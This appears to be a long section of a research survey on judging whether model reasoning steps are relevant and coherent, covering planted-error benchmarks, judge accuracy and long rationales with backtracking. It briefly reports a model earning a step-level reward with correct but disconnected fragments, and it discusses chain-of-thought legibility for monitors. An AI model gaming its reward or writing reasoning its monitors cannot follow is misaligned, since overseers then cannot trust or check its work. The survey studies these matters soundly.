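The following instructions are for a judge that sees the question, the earlier steps and one new step. They ask for yes/no verdicts in separate requests. For relevance:

> Judge only the new step. Answer YES if it is about the people, objects and quantities in the question and works toward what the question asks. Answer NO if it is about something else or works out something the solution does not need. Ignore calculation slips and numbers without a source. Answer UNSURE if the step is on topic but you cannot tell whether the solution needs it.

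For coherence:

> List every number and fact that the new step takes as given. For each, name the source: the question, an earlier step, or general knowledge limited to unit conversions, the calendar and the meanings of family terms. Check that it means the same thing in the source and the new step. Answer NO if any item has no source or changes its meaning. Otherwise, answer YES. Treat earlier results as correct. Ignore calculation errors and whether the step is useful.

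In the last step of the bad rationale, the sisters have 45 - 6 = 39 chocolates left. The relevance verdict should be YES, because the step gives the number of chocolates left, which is what the question asks for. The coherence verdict should be NO, because the 6 has no source and the 45 changes meaning. In the previous step, 45 was the sister's 10 extra chocolates plus the 35 they ate, but here it is the number they had before some were gone.

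The first calculation in that rationale, 42 - 32 = 10, is coherent because both numbers come from the question and keep their meanings. A judge that sees no later steps should answer UNSURE for relevance, because a solution could still use the difference. A tester who only wants to know whether a step is about the question can delete the requirement that the solution needs the step, which changes the verdict to YES.

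Neither instruction tests for calculation errors, so 74 - 35 = 38 passes both, and a separate validity check is needed to catch it. Asking for a list of sources also makes the coherence verdict easier to review. If the judge answers YES but gives "the question" as the source of the 6, a person or a short program can detect the mistake.

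## Testing the test with planted errors

Unlike Do and colleagues, most testers don't have human labels for every step. They can check a test with less work by putting known faults into good rationales and counting how many the test finds. This works for any kind of test, from a program that traces numbers to a language-model judge.

### How to plant an error

1. Collect rationales in which people have checked every step.
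2. Copy each one, make one change to the copy, and record what changed and where.
3. Run the test on the copy and on the untouched original, with the same prompt and threshold.
4. For each type of change, calculate the detection rate (the share of altered copies that the test flags) and the false positive rate (the share of originals that it flags).

The originals are essential, because a test that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

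| Change | What it tests | Leah's chocolates | Dambar Shah's grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | relevance | 19 + 42 = 61; 61 - 35 = 26 | another king replaces Dambar |
| Shuffle | coherence | 74 - 35 = 39; 32 + 42 = 74 | Krishna's son comes before Krishna's father |
| Delete | coherence | 74 - 35 = 39 | only Krishna's son remains |
| Replace one step | whether the step follows | 42 - 32 = 10; 74 - 35 = 39 | Krishna becomes Rudra's brother |

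A change doesn't always produce the intended fault. Swapping the two facts about the Shahs does no harm, so a test should pass the result. Replacing the addition with 42 - 32 = 10 creates a second fault, because the 74 in the next step no longer has a source. The tester has to label that step too, or a correct flag there will look like a false alarm. After a substitution, the tester should adjust the later steps to match. Otherwise the copy contradicts itself, and a judge could find the fault without looking at the question.

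### C2-Faith

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) planted errors in solutions from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to MATH problems in which people labeled about 800,000 steps. They used 450 solutions with at least five steps (median 13), all labeled as correct and useful. They changed only steps between 30% and 90% of the way through, so that a judge couldn't succeed by checking just the first or last step.

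In two of the three experiments, a language model rewrote one step so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. The model could flip an operation, swap quantities, add an unwarranted assumption or apply the wrong rule. In one example, "5! = 120" became "4! = 24", which is correct arithmetic but the wrong calculation for that solution.

In the first experiment, three judges saw the earlier steps and the altered one, and had to say whether it followed. In the second, they read the whole solution and had to name the first step that didn't follow. Mittal and Arike repeated both with the original solutions to measure false positives:

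| Judge | Bad steps detected | Sound steps flagged | Bad step located exactly | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most bad steps, though its lead over o4-mini was not statistically significant. It also flagged almost three times as many sound steps as o4-mini did. o4-mini was the best judge and DeepSeek-V3.1 the worst when ranked by the rate of flagging bad steps minus the rate of flagging sound ones.

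The judges found it much harder to identify the exact step than to notice that something was wrong. When reading whole solutions, they reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered ones but named the altered step in 56% to 68%. When they reported an error, 76% to 81% of their answers were within two steps of the altered step. On average, they pointed to a step before it.

The false positive rates are higher for whole solutions partly because a judge has more chances to flag a sound step. If o4-mini wrongly flagged each step of a sound 13-step solution with an independent probability of 10.4%, it would flag 76% of such solutions. It actually flagged 40.4%, so its false alarms may cluster in certain solutions, or it may be less likely to flag a step when it reads the whole solution at once.

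The design may also have caused some false alarms. In both experiments, the judges received the steps but not the question, so a sound step that took a number from the question could look unsupported. Anyone who reuses the design should also give the judges the question.

The planted errors were fairly easy to detect. All three judges caught 79.8% of them in the first experiment. Those o4-mini missed tended to contain fewer mathematical symbols. It caught 93.1% of swapped numbers and 94.9% of swapped operators, but only 81.1% of moderate rewrites, which changed more of the wording. The last figure is from just 37 examples, but it suggests that faults in the language template are harder to detect than faults in the numbers.

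Mittal and Arike suggest that several judges together could detect more than 98% of the errors. But if a tester counts a step as an error whenever any of the three judges flags it, the false positive rate can't be lower than DeepSeek-V3.1's 29.6%.

### Missing steps

The third experiment measured what Mittal and Arike call coverage, meaning whether a rationale includes all the reasoning it needs. This is different from query coverage. They randomly deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to score the remaining rationale from 0 to 4. This time the judges could see the question. A 4 means all the reasoning is there, a 3 means most of it is, and a 2 means several important steps are missing.

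| Average score | 10% deleted | 70% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.82 | 2.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.90 | 3.29 |
| o4-mini | 3.75 | 2.91 |
| Reference | 3.47 | 2.17 |

The judges still gave scores of about 3 when 70% of the middle steps were gone. In a 13-step solution, that means losing six of the eight middle steps, or just under half of the whole solution. A judge should still notice a gap that large. The judges' scores also tracked the reference scores only weakly, with a rank correlation at 70% deletion of 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

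GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges, produced the reference scores with access to the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. Mittal and Arike argue that using its scores as the reference didn't noticeably favor GPT-4.1, because o4-mini's average was closer to the reference at every level of deletion. That is reasonable evidence about the ranking of the judges, but it doesn't show that the reference is correct. A model with a list of deleted steps may lower the score for each one, even if a reader wouldn't miss it. The experiment shows that judges gave higher scores when they couldn't see what was missing, but the size of their error is uncertain without human scores.

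### How many flags are right

A tester who uses a judge on real rationales needs to know how many of its flags are correct. This depends on how common bad steps are, as well as on the judge's two rates:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Here $b$ is the share of steps that are bad, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false positive rate.

If 5% of steps are bad, then at o4-mini's rates from the first experiment, the judge would flag 46 of the 50 bad steps in every 1,000. It would also flag 10.4% of the 950 sound steps, or about 99. Only 46 of its about 145 flags, or about 32%, would be right.

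| Judge | 1% of steps bad | 5% bad | 20% bad | 50% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 28% | 64% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3% | 14% | 44% | 76% |
| o4-mini | 8% | 32% | 69% | 90% |

The last column is close to the conditions of the experiment, where half the steps were altered. A judge that looks good under those conditions can still produce mostly false alarms on a strong model's rationales, because they contain few mistakes.

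When bad steps are rare, reducing false positives helps more than improving detection. If 5% of steps are bad, raising o4-mini's detection rate to 100% would increase the share of its flags that are correct only from 32% to 34%, while halving its false positive rate would increase it to 48%. A tester should therefore include many sound steps. A measured false positive rate of 10.4% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 450 sound steps, and more than 8 with 50.

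In this example, the judge's passes are more reliable than its flags. Only four of the 855 steps it passes are bad, so it can help decide which steps a person should read, even though most of the steps it flags will be fine.

### PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, planted a wider range of errors. They also started from correct PRM800K solutions and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain errors of a given type. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labeled steps in nine categories. Two are especially relevant here:

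- Prerequisite sensitivity tests whether an evaluator notices that a necessary premise, assumption or condition is missing. This is close to coherence in the sense of supplied preconditions.
- Non-redundancy tests whether it notices steps that the solution doesn't need. This is close to relevance if a relevant step has to help.

Another category, step consistency, covers steps that contradict each other. The score for each category, PRMScore, is the macro-F1 over faulty and sound steps. These are some of the results, in percent:

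| Evaluator | Overall | Missing prerequisites | Redundant steps | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.8 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.8 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 71.3 |
| o1-mini | 68.8 | 61.8 | 65.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 60.3 | 50.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 62.5 | 57.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 57.4 | 47.4 | 55.3 | 71.6 |

The human scores come from three volunteers with bachelor's degrees who judged 450 samples, so experts might do better. Song and colleagues tested o1-mini on only 394 samples to save money.

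An evaluator can score in the sixties overall and still be poor at detecting errors. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a smaller relative of the 72B model in the table, had an F1 of 91.5 on sound steps and 39.4 on faulty ones, which average to an overall score of 65.5. Many evaluators passed too many faulty steps. ReasonEval-7B, another model trained to score steps, accepted 95.5% of sound steps but caught only 21.2% of faulty ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking caught about half of the faulty steps.

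The official PRMBench leaderboard lists 68.8 as its top score, but newer systems have scored higher. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report 74.6 for a 14-billion-parameter model, with 65.9 on missing prerequisites and 69.5 on redundant steps. The model scores each step using the question, its verdicts on the earlier steps, and the later steps. Zi and colleagues combined a trained model with a program that checks calculations. Their system scored 63.5 on missing prerequisites but only 52.5 on redundant steps. The program can't help much with redundancy because an unnecessary calculation can still be correct.

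*GPRM*'s training data may overlap with the benchmark. Its second training stage used difficult examples from PRM800K, which is also the source of PRMBench. Pisano and Navigli left their own models trained on PRM800K out of the PRMBench comparison for this reason. But the overlap can't explain most of *GPRM*'s lead, because the 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.9 before the second stage and 73.9 after it.

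These results are weak evidence of how well the strongest general models would do. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Hard2Verify, another benchmark for judging reasoning, but none on PRMBench. The closest recent evidence is from medicine. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, planted 14 types of error in answers to medical questions. The best of 20 prompted models, GPT-5.4, had a PRMScore of 75.4. A small model that they trained on similar errors reached 86.6, but still failed to detect nearly half of the missing prerequisites.

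### Whether one skill implies another

Lee and Hockenmaier compared evaluators' PRMBench scores for detecting contradictions, which they treat as validity errors, and missing prerequisites, which they treat as coherence errors. Evaluators that were good at detecting one were generally good at detecting the other, and Lee and Hockenmaier conclude that the two skills are very likely transferable.

This is encouraging for a tester who has labels for only one kind of error, but the correlation across evaluators could simply mean that stronger models are better at detecting both. GPT-4o also planted both kinds of error, so an evaluator that picks up on its style could score higher on both. Qwen2.5-Math-72B is one exception to the correlation, with one of the best scores in the table for contradictions, 71.6, but only 47.4 for missing prerequisites. A high score on contradictions is therefore a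 reason to expect a judge to notice missing steps, but the tester should still delete some steps and check that it does.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to relevance. On REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues' dataset of factual questions, Lee and Hockenmaier found only a weak correlation between skill at judging validity and skill at judging groundedness, the criterion closest to relevance. Planted errors that substitute numbers or names therefore need a separate test.

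### What planted errors miss

Planted errors can differ from the mistakes models make on their own. A model that misreads a number usually carries the mistake through the rest of its solution, so the steps remain consistent with each other. Mittal and Arike changed one step and left the later ones as they were, so their altered solutions often contain contradictions. *MedPRMBench* has a more realistic example, in which step 5 of the altered rationale includes an invented test result, steps 8 and 9 rely on it, and the final diagnosis is still correct.

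An evaluator can also learn to recognize the edits. ROSCOE's scores tracked planted errors much better than they tracked human judgments, and *GPRM* shows a similar pattern. The first stage of the model's training used solutions with planted errors. On PRMBench, the 14-billion-parameter version beat o1-mini by 74.6 to 68.8. On *ProcessBench*, for which Zheng and colleagues had experts mark mistakes that models had made on their own, o1-mini led by 87.9 to 75.8. The two benchmarks also use different tasks and scoring, so the type of error may not fully explain the reversal. Still, a tester who had only the PRMBench scores could choose the wrong judge for natural mistakes.

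Random deletion can remove steps that aren't needed. The good rationale about Leah can lose the line saying that Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42, because the question gives both numbers. PRM800K solutions contain similar lines, such as one that says only that it remains to compute the sines. If a tester deletes such a line, the judge is right to give full marks. Mittal and Arike reduced this problem by using solutions in which annotators had marked every step as useful, but a useful step can still be obvious enough to omit.

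A better method is to draw the dependency graph first and delete only steps that a later step needs. *MedPRMBench* did something similar by mapping which evidence supports which conclusion, marking the prerequisites, and choosing which of them to delete.

The original solutions may also contain errors. Pisano and Navigli point out that PRM800K's annotators qualified by agreeing with reference labels at least 75% of the time, so some of the labels may be wrong. If 2% of steps labeled positive were actually faulty, and the errors were independent, 23% of the 13-step solutions would contain at least one. Some of the "false positives" in *C2-Faith* could therefore be real errors. Reading a sample of the flagged originals would show roughly how many.

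The label for a planted error can also conflict with the tester's definitions. In one PRMBench example, a solution needs a product of sines but starts working on a sum instead. One step gives the standard formula for a sum of two sines, which is true, but Song and colleagues label the step as faulty. GPT-4o also marked it as faulty, while Gemini marked it as correct. A tester who judges validity and relevance separately would call the step valid but irrelevant, so Gemini's answer is right about validity but wrong about relevance.

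### Adding human labels

A tester can fill these gaps by having people label a sample of unaltered rationales from the model the test will be used on. The labels give an estimate of how common bad steps are, which is an input to the formula for correct flags, and they show whether the judge can find natural mistakes.

At least two people should label the same steps without seeing each other's answers. For *MedPRMBench*, physicians did this for 5,763 steps from altered rationales. They agreed on whether a step was wrong 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69, which implies that they would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance. They still disagreed on about 15% of the steps, even though every rationale contained a planted error. A judge that disagrees with one physician on 15% of steps may therefore be no worse than the other physician.

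Human review also improved the training data. In a matched comparison, the model trained on physician-reviewed labels found 6.55 percentage points more of the faulty steps than the one trained on unreviewed labels. It also raised false alarms in only 2.1% of sound rationales, compared with 5.6% for the other model.

The review process may have removed some of the hardest cases, though. The team accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and discarded the 1,600 candidates, out of 14,982, that failed this vote. In some of those, the physician may have been right and the models wrong, and those are the cases a tester would want to keep. It's better to have another person settle disagreements, and to report separately any steps that remain disputed.

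A program can supply exact labels for some artificial problems. Pisano and Navigli generated almost a million steps from planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which each step is a move. A planner scores a move 0 if its preconditions aren't met, 0.75 if it is legal but not part of a best solution, and 1 if it is part of a best solution. These scores separate steps that lack a prerequisite from steps that are only inefficient, and they avoid disagreement between annotators. However, the text comes from templates and is less natural than a model's own reasoning, so a judge that does well on it still needs to be checked on real rationales.

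## Long reasoning with backtracking and self-correction

Most of the tests so far assume that a rationale runs straight from the question to the answer. Reasoning models write differently. They try an approach, notice a problem, go back, try something else and check the result, often more than once. Suppose such a model answers the question about Leah's chocolates like this:

1. 32 + 42 = 74
2. 74 - 53 = 21
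3. No, they ate 35, not 53.
4. 74 - 35 = 39

The model misread 35 as 53, then corrected the error. Few teachers would call this solution unsound, but several of the tests would score it as unsound. A judge that looks for the earliest mistake stops at step 2. If a tester uses the lowest step score as the score for the whole rationale, step 2 determines that score. ROSCOE's self-consistency score should also be low, because it penalizes any contradiction between two steps, and step 3 contradicts step 2 in order to correct it. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that a wrong step gets low scores for both validity and utility even if the model immediately corrects it.

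Repeated checks cause a different problem. Suppose the model checks its answer by computing 39 + 35 = 74 and later repeats the check. The second check is correct and is about the chocolates, but it adds nothing to the solution. A judge that requires every step to help would mark it as irrelevant.

The tests can also be too lenient. A program that traces operands adds every result to its list of sources, so it would accept a later step that used the 21 even after the model had retracted it. When the model retracts a number, the program should remove that number and any results calculated from it.

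In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show both kinds of failure in a real rationale. In their system, a language model converts each step into one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, making an assumption or closing a branch. A program then tracks what the rationale has established at each point. In one logic puzzle, Qwen3-8B split the problem into two cases. A process reward model missed a step that contradicted its own case's assumption, then wrongly flagged the correct retraction 22 steps later.

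Four researchers reviewed steps that the two methods had flagged as unsupported. They confirmed 78% of ARBOR's flags and only 9% of the process reward model's. The comparison puts the reward model at a disadvantage because it specializes in mathematics, while the tasks were logic puzzles, planning problems and a game of making 24 from given numbers. Li, Wang and colleagues also made it flag as much text as ARBOR did, regardless of how much it would have flagged based on its scores alone. The tasks also favor ARBOR because a program can work out the exact state of such puzzles, which it can't do for open-ended reasoning or mathematical proofs.

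### Extracting the path that supports the answer

A tester can avoid many of these failures by separating the steps that support the answer from the rest:

1. Label each step by its function: deriving something, trying an approach, checking, retracting, repeating or answering.
2. Link each step to the earlier steps that it uses, checks, retracts or repeats.
3. Start at the answer the model gave and follow the links backward through the steps that supplied its inputs. These steps form the supporting path.
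4. Score the path and the remaining steps separately.

For the rationale above, this gives:

| Step | Function | Linked to | On the path | Operands traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 + 42 = 74 | derives | the question | yes | 2/2 |
| 74 - 53 = 21 | derives | step 1 | no | 1/2 |
| They ate 35, not 53 | retracts | step 2 | no | none to trace |
| 74 - 35 = 39 | derives | step 1 and the question | yes | 2/2 |

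The whole rationale has 5 of 6 operands traced, and the path has 4 of 4.

A score of 4 of 4 means that the final answer is based entirely on the question's numbers. If the model had stopped at 21, the path would have been the first two steps and scored 3 of 4. The path's score is the better figure for deciding whether a rationale supports its answer. But it doesn't measure how often a model misreads its input, because a rationale without the slip would also score 4 of 4.

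The 5 of 6 figure is more useful for that, and for a developer deciding whether to keep the slip when training a model on these rationales. It's a poor basis for comparing rationales of different lengths, because checking the answer with 39 + 35 = 74 would raise it to 7 of 8, and repeating the check would raise it to 9 of 10, even though the slip is still there.

The remaining steps score 1 of 2, and a tester should also record whether the model retracted the faulty one. A retraction shows that the model's checking caught the mistake. An unnoticed error may do no harm if it is off the path to the answer, but it suggests that the next error could end up in an answer.

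### CoTJudger

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, automate most of this procedure in order to measure how much of a rationale is redundant. GPT-5 divides the text into steps, labels their functions and finds every candidate answer. A program links each step to the next and adds shortcuts around steps that the model later corrected or rejected, and around checks that only confirmed an earlier step. It then lists the routes from the start to each correct answer. GPT-5 reads these routes, shortest first, until it finds one from which the answer follows. The redundancy ratio is

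$$R = \frac{|V| - L}{|V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of steps in the rationale and $L$ the number on the chosen route.

For short rationales, the ratio depends heavily on the labels. If GPT-5 labels "they ate 35, not 53" as a correction, the shortcut runs from step 1 to step 3, which skips one of the four steps, and the ratio is 25%. If GPT-5 labels it as a reflection that rejects step 2, the shortcut runs from step 1 to step 4, which skips two steps, and the ratio is 50%.

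Li, Shi and colleagues gave 21 models 896 questions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Here are five of the results:

| Model | Accuracy | Steps | Steps on the route | Redundancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 10.7 | 7.0 | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.4% | 21.5 | 9.1 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.5% | 21.8 | 11.9 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.8% | 149.8 | 12.4 | 78% |
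| Qwen3-Max | 85.3% | 181.2 | 46.8 | 87% |

For 15 of the 21 models, more than half of the steps in a rationale were redundant on average. The supporting paths varied much less in length than the full rationales, averaging 7 to 13 steps for every model except Qwen3-Max. A test that scores only the supporting path would therefore judge about a dozen steps instead of a hundred or more, with fewer chances for a false alarm.

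The comparison between models is less reliable. Gemini 3 Pro used about 390 tokens per step and Qwen3-Max about 38. A difference this large suggests that Gemini's visible text was a summary of longer reasoning, or that its steps were much coarser. Either would make its rationales look more efficient than they were.

To validate the method, Li, Shi and colleagues ran it three times on 2,688 rationales and found that its labels and step counts were more than 92% consistent. They also had GPT-5 rewrite each extracted route with the answer hidden, then gave the rewrite to the original model, which reached the same answer 95.1% of the time. This shows that the routes kept enough information to reach the answer, though a capable model may have filled some gaps. It doesn't show that the labels were right or that the discarded steps were unnecessary.

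CoTJudger looks for a route to a correct answer, even if the model later abandoned that answer. Anyone who adapts it to test coherence should look for a route to the model's final answer instead, whether or not that answer is correct. In one example, a small DeepSeek model had to pick the humorous edit of the film title "Rain Man". It chose "ruin man", which was correct, then kept reasoning and finally answered "rain men". A route to "ruin man" doesn't show whether the rationale supports "rain men".

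### Whether abandoned steps do harm

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) found in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* that abandoned attempts have an effect, so a tester can't assume that everything off the path is safe to discard. They collected 16 rationales per question from each of ten models and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw a graph of each one, marking abandoned branches. Among rationales for the same question, those with a larger share of steps in abandoned branches were less likely to be right. This was true of all ten models, in both mathematics and science.

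They then took 240 rationales that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off after an abandoned branch, and had the model continue eight times from there. They did the same with the branch deleted, and with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer:

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
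| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch helped in every case, so approaches the models had given up still influenced them. Because all of these rationales had ended in wrong answers, the experiment probably overstates the harm from a typical abandoned branch. It also doesn't show that the steps in those branches were incorrect. Feng, Kempe and colleagues stress that "failed" means only that the model abandoned the attempt, and that a rationale can end in a wrong answer without any failed steps.

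Backtracking is therefore at most a warning sign. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how eight models infer explanations from evidence, likewise found more backtracking and uncertainty around the middle of rationales with wrong answers. It compared rationales within each dataset rather than for the same question, so harder questions may account for some of the difference. Unresolved contradictions were more common in the wrong rationales from the first steps on, and they are more useful to look for in a coherence test than words like "wait".

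ARBOR's results also show that the type of abandoned or repeated step matters. Compared with other rationales of the same length on the same task, those with a redundant repeated check had 0.37 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, while those with a derivation that the established facts didn't permit had 2.9 times the odds. The models' own checks caught fewer than a third of those bad derivations. A test that penalized redundant checks and bad derivations equally would be hard to interpret.

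### Separating coherence from length

When a tester scores a long rationale as a whole, repetition can affect every criterion. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that five open models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning after reaching their final answer. Their system, PUMA, compares each step with the one before. If the two are similar in meaning, it asks the model for a trial answer, and it normally stops the reasoning once two such answers agree with high confidence. Across five benchmarks, PUMA reduced token use by 26.2% with little change in accuracy.

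GPT-5.4 then scored the shortened rationales from 10 to 100 on four separate criteria. The table also includes DEER, an older method that stops as soon as the model is confident in a trial answer:

| Criterion | Full rationale | PUMA | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 67.6 | 64.8 | 62.4 |
| Coherence | 41.5 | 57.5 | 37.9 |
| Conciseness | 15.7 | 40.2 | 19.1 |
| Justification | 51.8 | 54.8 | 46.7 |

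Reporting the four scores separately shows a trade-off that their average would hide. PUMA's rationales were slightly less complete than the full ones, but the average rose from 44.1 to 54.3.

Stopping early removes the end of a rationale, but it can't supply a premise that an earlier step lacked. Coherence therefore rose either because the removed endings contained many incoherent steps or because the judge counted repetition as incoherence. The large gain in conciseness could also have raised the coherence score through a halo effect. A tester who defines coherence as each step having the inputs it needs should tell the judge not to lower the score for repetition.

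### Reinforcement learning and the consistency of steps

Long reasoning of this kind became common after developers began to train models with reinforcement learning. When only the final answer earns a reward, it's not obvious how training affects the steps. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with this kind of reward. They then used GPT-4o to check the model's rationales for false premises, wrong rules, calculation errors and formatting errors. They counted a rationale as coherent if it had none of these errors. This definition is closer to validity than to whether the steps are in order or have the inputs they need.

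Samineni and colleagues checked coherence only when the answer was right, so the problems that both models solved allow a fairer comparison. On those, the trained model had coherent rationales more often than the original, reaching up to 96%. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% had a coherent rationale after training. The original model's rate on these problems was 0% by definition, because it got all of them wrong.

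Samineni and colleagues conclude that training can improve local coherence without making solutions valid or correct. This may be true, but their data can't show it because they never measured coherence in rationales with wrong answers. The judge was also weak, labeling only 57.8% of a human-annotated set correctly. Half of that set appears to have had no errors, so a judge that always answered "no errors" would have scored about 50%.

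Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used the same small model and dataset to compare different rewards. One reward depended on the final answer, another on the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, and others mixed the two. They also measured how many rationales were free of contradictions, invalid transformations and unsupported jumps, whether or not the answer was right:

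| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 questions | Sound rationales out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1% | 25 |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 18 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 27 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the published proportions. Rewarding only the steps gave the best accuracy but by far the fewest sound rationales. On this measure, only the mixed reward improved both the reasoning and the accuracy, whereas Palandye and colleagues conclude that step rewards improve both. Rewarding only the steps probably produced so few sound rationales because the step reward checks each calculation against a list and ignores how the calculations connect. The model can therefore earn the reward with a long series of correct fragments. This is consistent with the rationales from this condition differing most in length from the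 reference solutions.

With the answer-only reward, the number of sound rationales fell from 25 to 18, whereas Samineni and colleagues report an improvement. With 45 questions, that difference could easily be due to chance. Both experiments used a very small model on problems that take a few steps, so it is still unknown how this training affects coherence over hundreds of steps.

### Reasoning text that is hard to read

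In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility separately, from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that the user can follow easily, because no one can trace an input through text that makes no sense. They also score coverage, which, as in *C2-Faith*, means whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Exploring a wrong approach does not lower either score, so both suit long rationales better than most older tests do.

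Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the legibility and coverage of five models' correct responses to difficult questions. Legibility scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and coverage scores from 95.3% to 99.4%. When the researchers deliberately garbled rationales or removed steps, the relevant score fell, so the judge could detect these changes. But they excluded wrong answers because a confused model may write confusing text. The high scores therefore provide little evidence about rationales in which the model became confused.

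*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues as evidence that reasoning text may be becoming less readable. It proposes that developers publish an average legibility score for each type of task, given by a judge calibrated against human ratings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already report evidence on legibility, but they define and measure it differently.

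A strong judge may also follow text that other readers can't. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models incomplete rationales and measured how well they could finish the task. Across 84,000 rationales from 12 models, the best-performing and the most efficient models produced the rationales that were least useful to weaker models. Rationales that weaker models could use were also generally easier for weak monitors to verify in mathematics and logic, though less so when the reasoning depended on facts. A shorter rationale may therefore score well on redundancy because it omits steps that a less capable reader needs.

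A tester can add a third verdict, "unreadable", for steps whose inputs nobody can identify. Marking these steps as incoherent would confuse a missing premise with one that is present but illegible.

### What remains undecided

Researchers have not settled whether a sensible but abandoned attempt is relevant. Suppose a model tries to solve an equation by factoring, finds that it doesn't factor, and uses the quadratic formula instead. The attempt is relevant under Wang and colleagues' definition because it is about the question. Under Do and colleagues' definition, the verdict depends on what the judge can see. A judge that reads only up to the attempt should pass it, since factoring could have worked, but one that knows how the solution ends may call it unnecessary.

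It seems fairer to judge an attempt by the steps before it than by its outcome, which the model didn't yet know. Whether the attempt helped is a separate question of utility. But this approach would pass a model that tried twenty plausible methods and gave up on each too early, so the tester also needs to count the attempts.

Even in puzzles, it is difficult to define when a model has abandoned a branch too early. ARBOR can calculate whether an abandoned branch could still have led to a solution, but human reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps it flagged as premature switches. They confirmed 27% of the steps flagged by searching for words such as "alternatively", and half of all the steps flagged this way left a branch that could no longer succeed.

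Papers also disagree about repeated checks. CoTJudger treats a check that confirms an earlier step as redundant, while Emmons and colleagues don't penalize it. In ARBOR's data, repeating a check changed the verdict less than 5% of the time. Whether the repeated check is wasteful depends on how serious a mistake would be, which a test of relevance can't measure.

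## What relevance and coherence say about the answer and the model

People who test a rationale for relevance and coherence usually also want to know whether a pass means that the answer is more likely to be right, or that the model reached it the way the rationale describes. Researchers have studied both questions by corrupting rationales, first in prompts and then in training data, and by measuring which steps change a model's answer.

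### Spoiled examples in the prompt

Wang and colleagues put worked examples, including the ones about Leah's chocolates and Dambar Shah's grandchild, into prompts for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. For each condition, they spoiled every example in the same way, then gave the model new questions: 800 from GSM8K and all 125 from Bamboogle, a set of multi-step factual questions. They also measured how well the intermediate numbers in the model's rationales matched those in the reference solutions.

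| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K intermediate numbers (F1) | Bamboogle answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no rationale | 15.4 | n/a | 20.6 |
| Sound rationales | 48.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 43.9 | 39.4 |
| Shuffled numbers or entities | 35.8 | 39.2 | 37.4 |
| Shuffled wording | 25.8 | 28.3 | 32.1 |
| No coherence (both shuffled) | 23.1 | 29.4 | 33.8 |
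| Irrelevant numbers or entities | 27.5 | 26.2 | 34.0 |
| Irrelevant wording | 32.8 | 34.0 | 29.4 |
| No relevance (both irrelevant) | 11.0 | 11.9 | 23.9 |

Invalid reasoning did surprisingly little damage on GSM8K. Sound rationales raised the model's accuracy by 33 points, and invalid ones kept 24 of those, or 73%. The model kept 81% of its total accuracy, and Wang and colleagues concluded that valid examples matter only a little, but that figure counts the 15.4% it got right with no rationale, so 73% is the fairer comparison. The loss is also too large to be chance. Only one of the two prompts led to the right answer on 196 questions, and it was the sound one on 134 of them. On Bamboogle, it was the sound one on 14 of 20 such questions, which could be chance.

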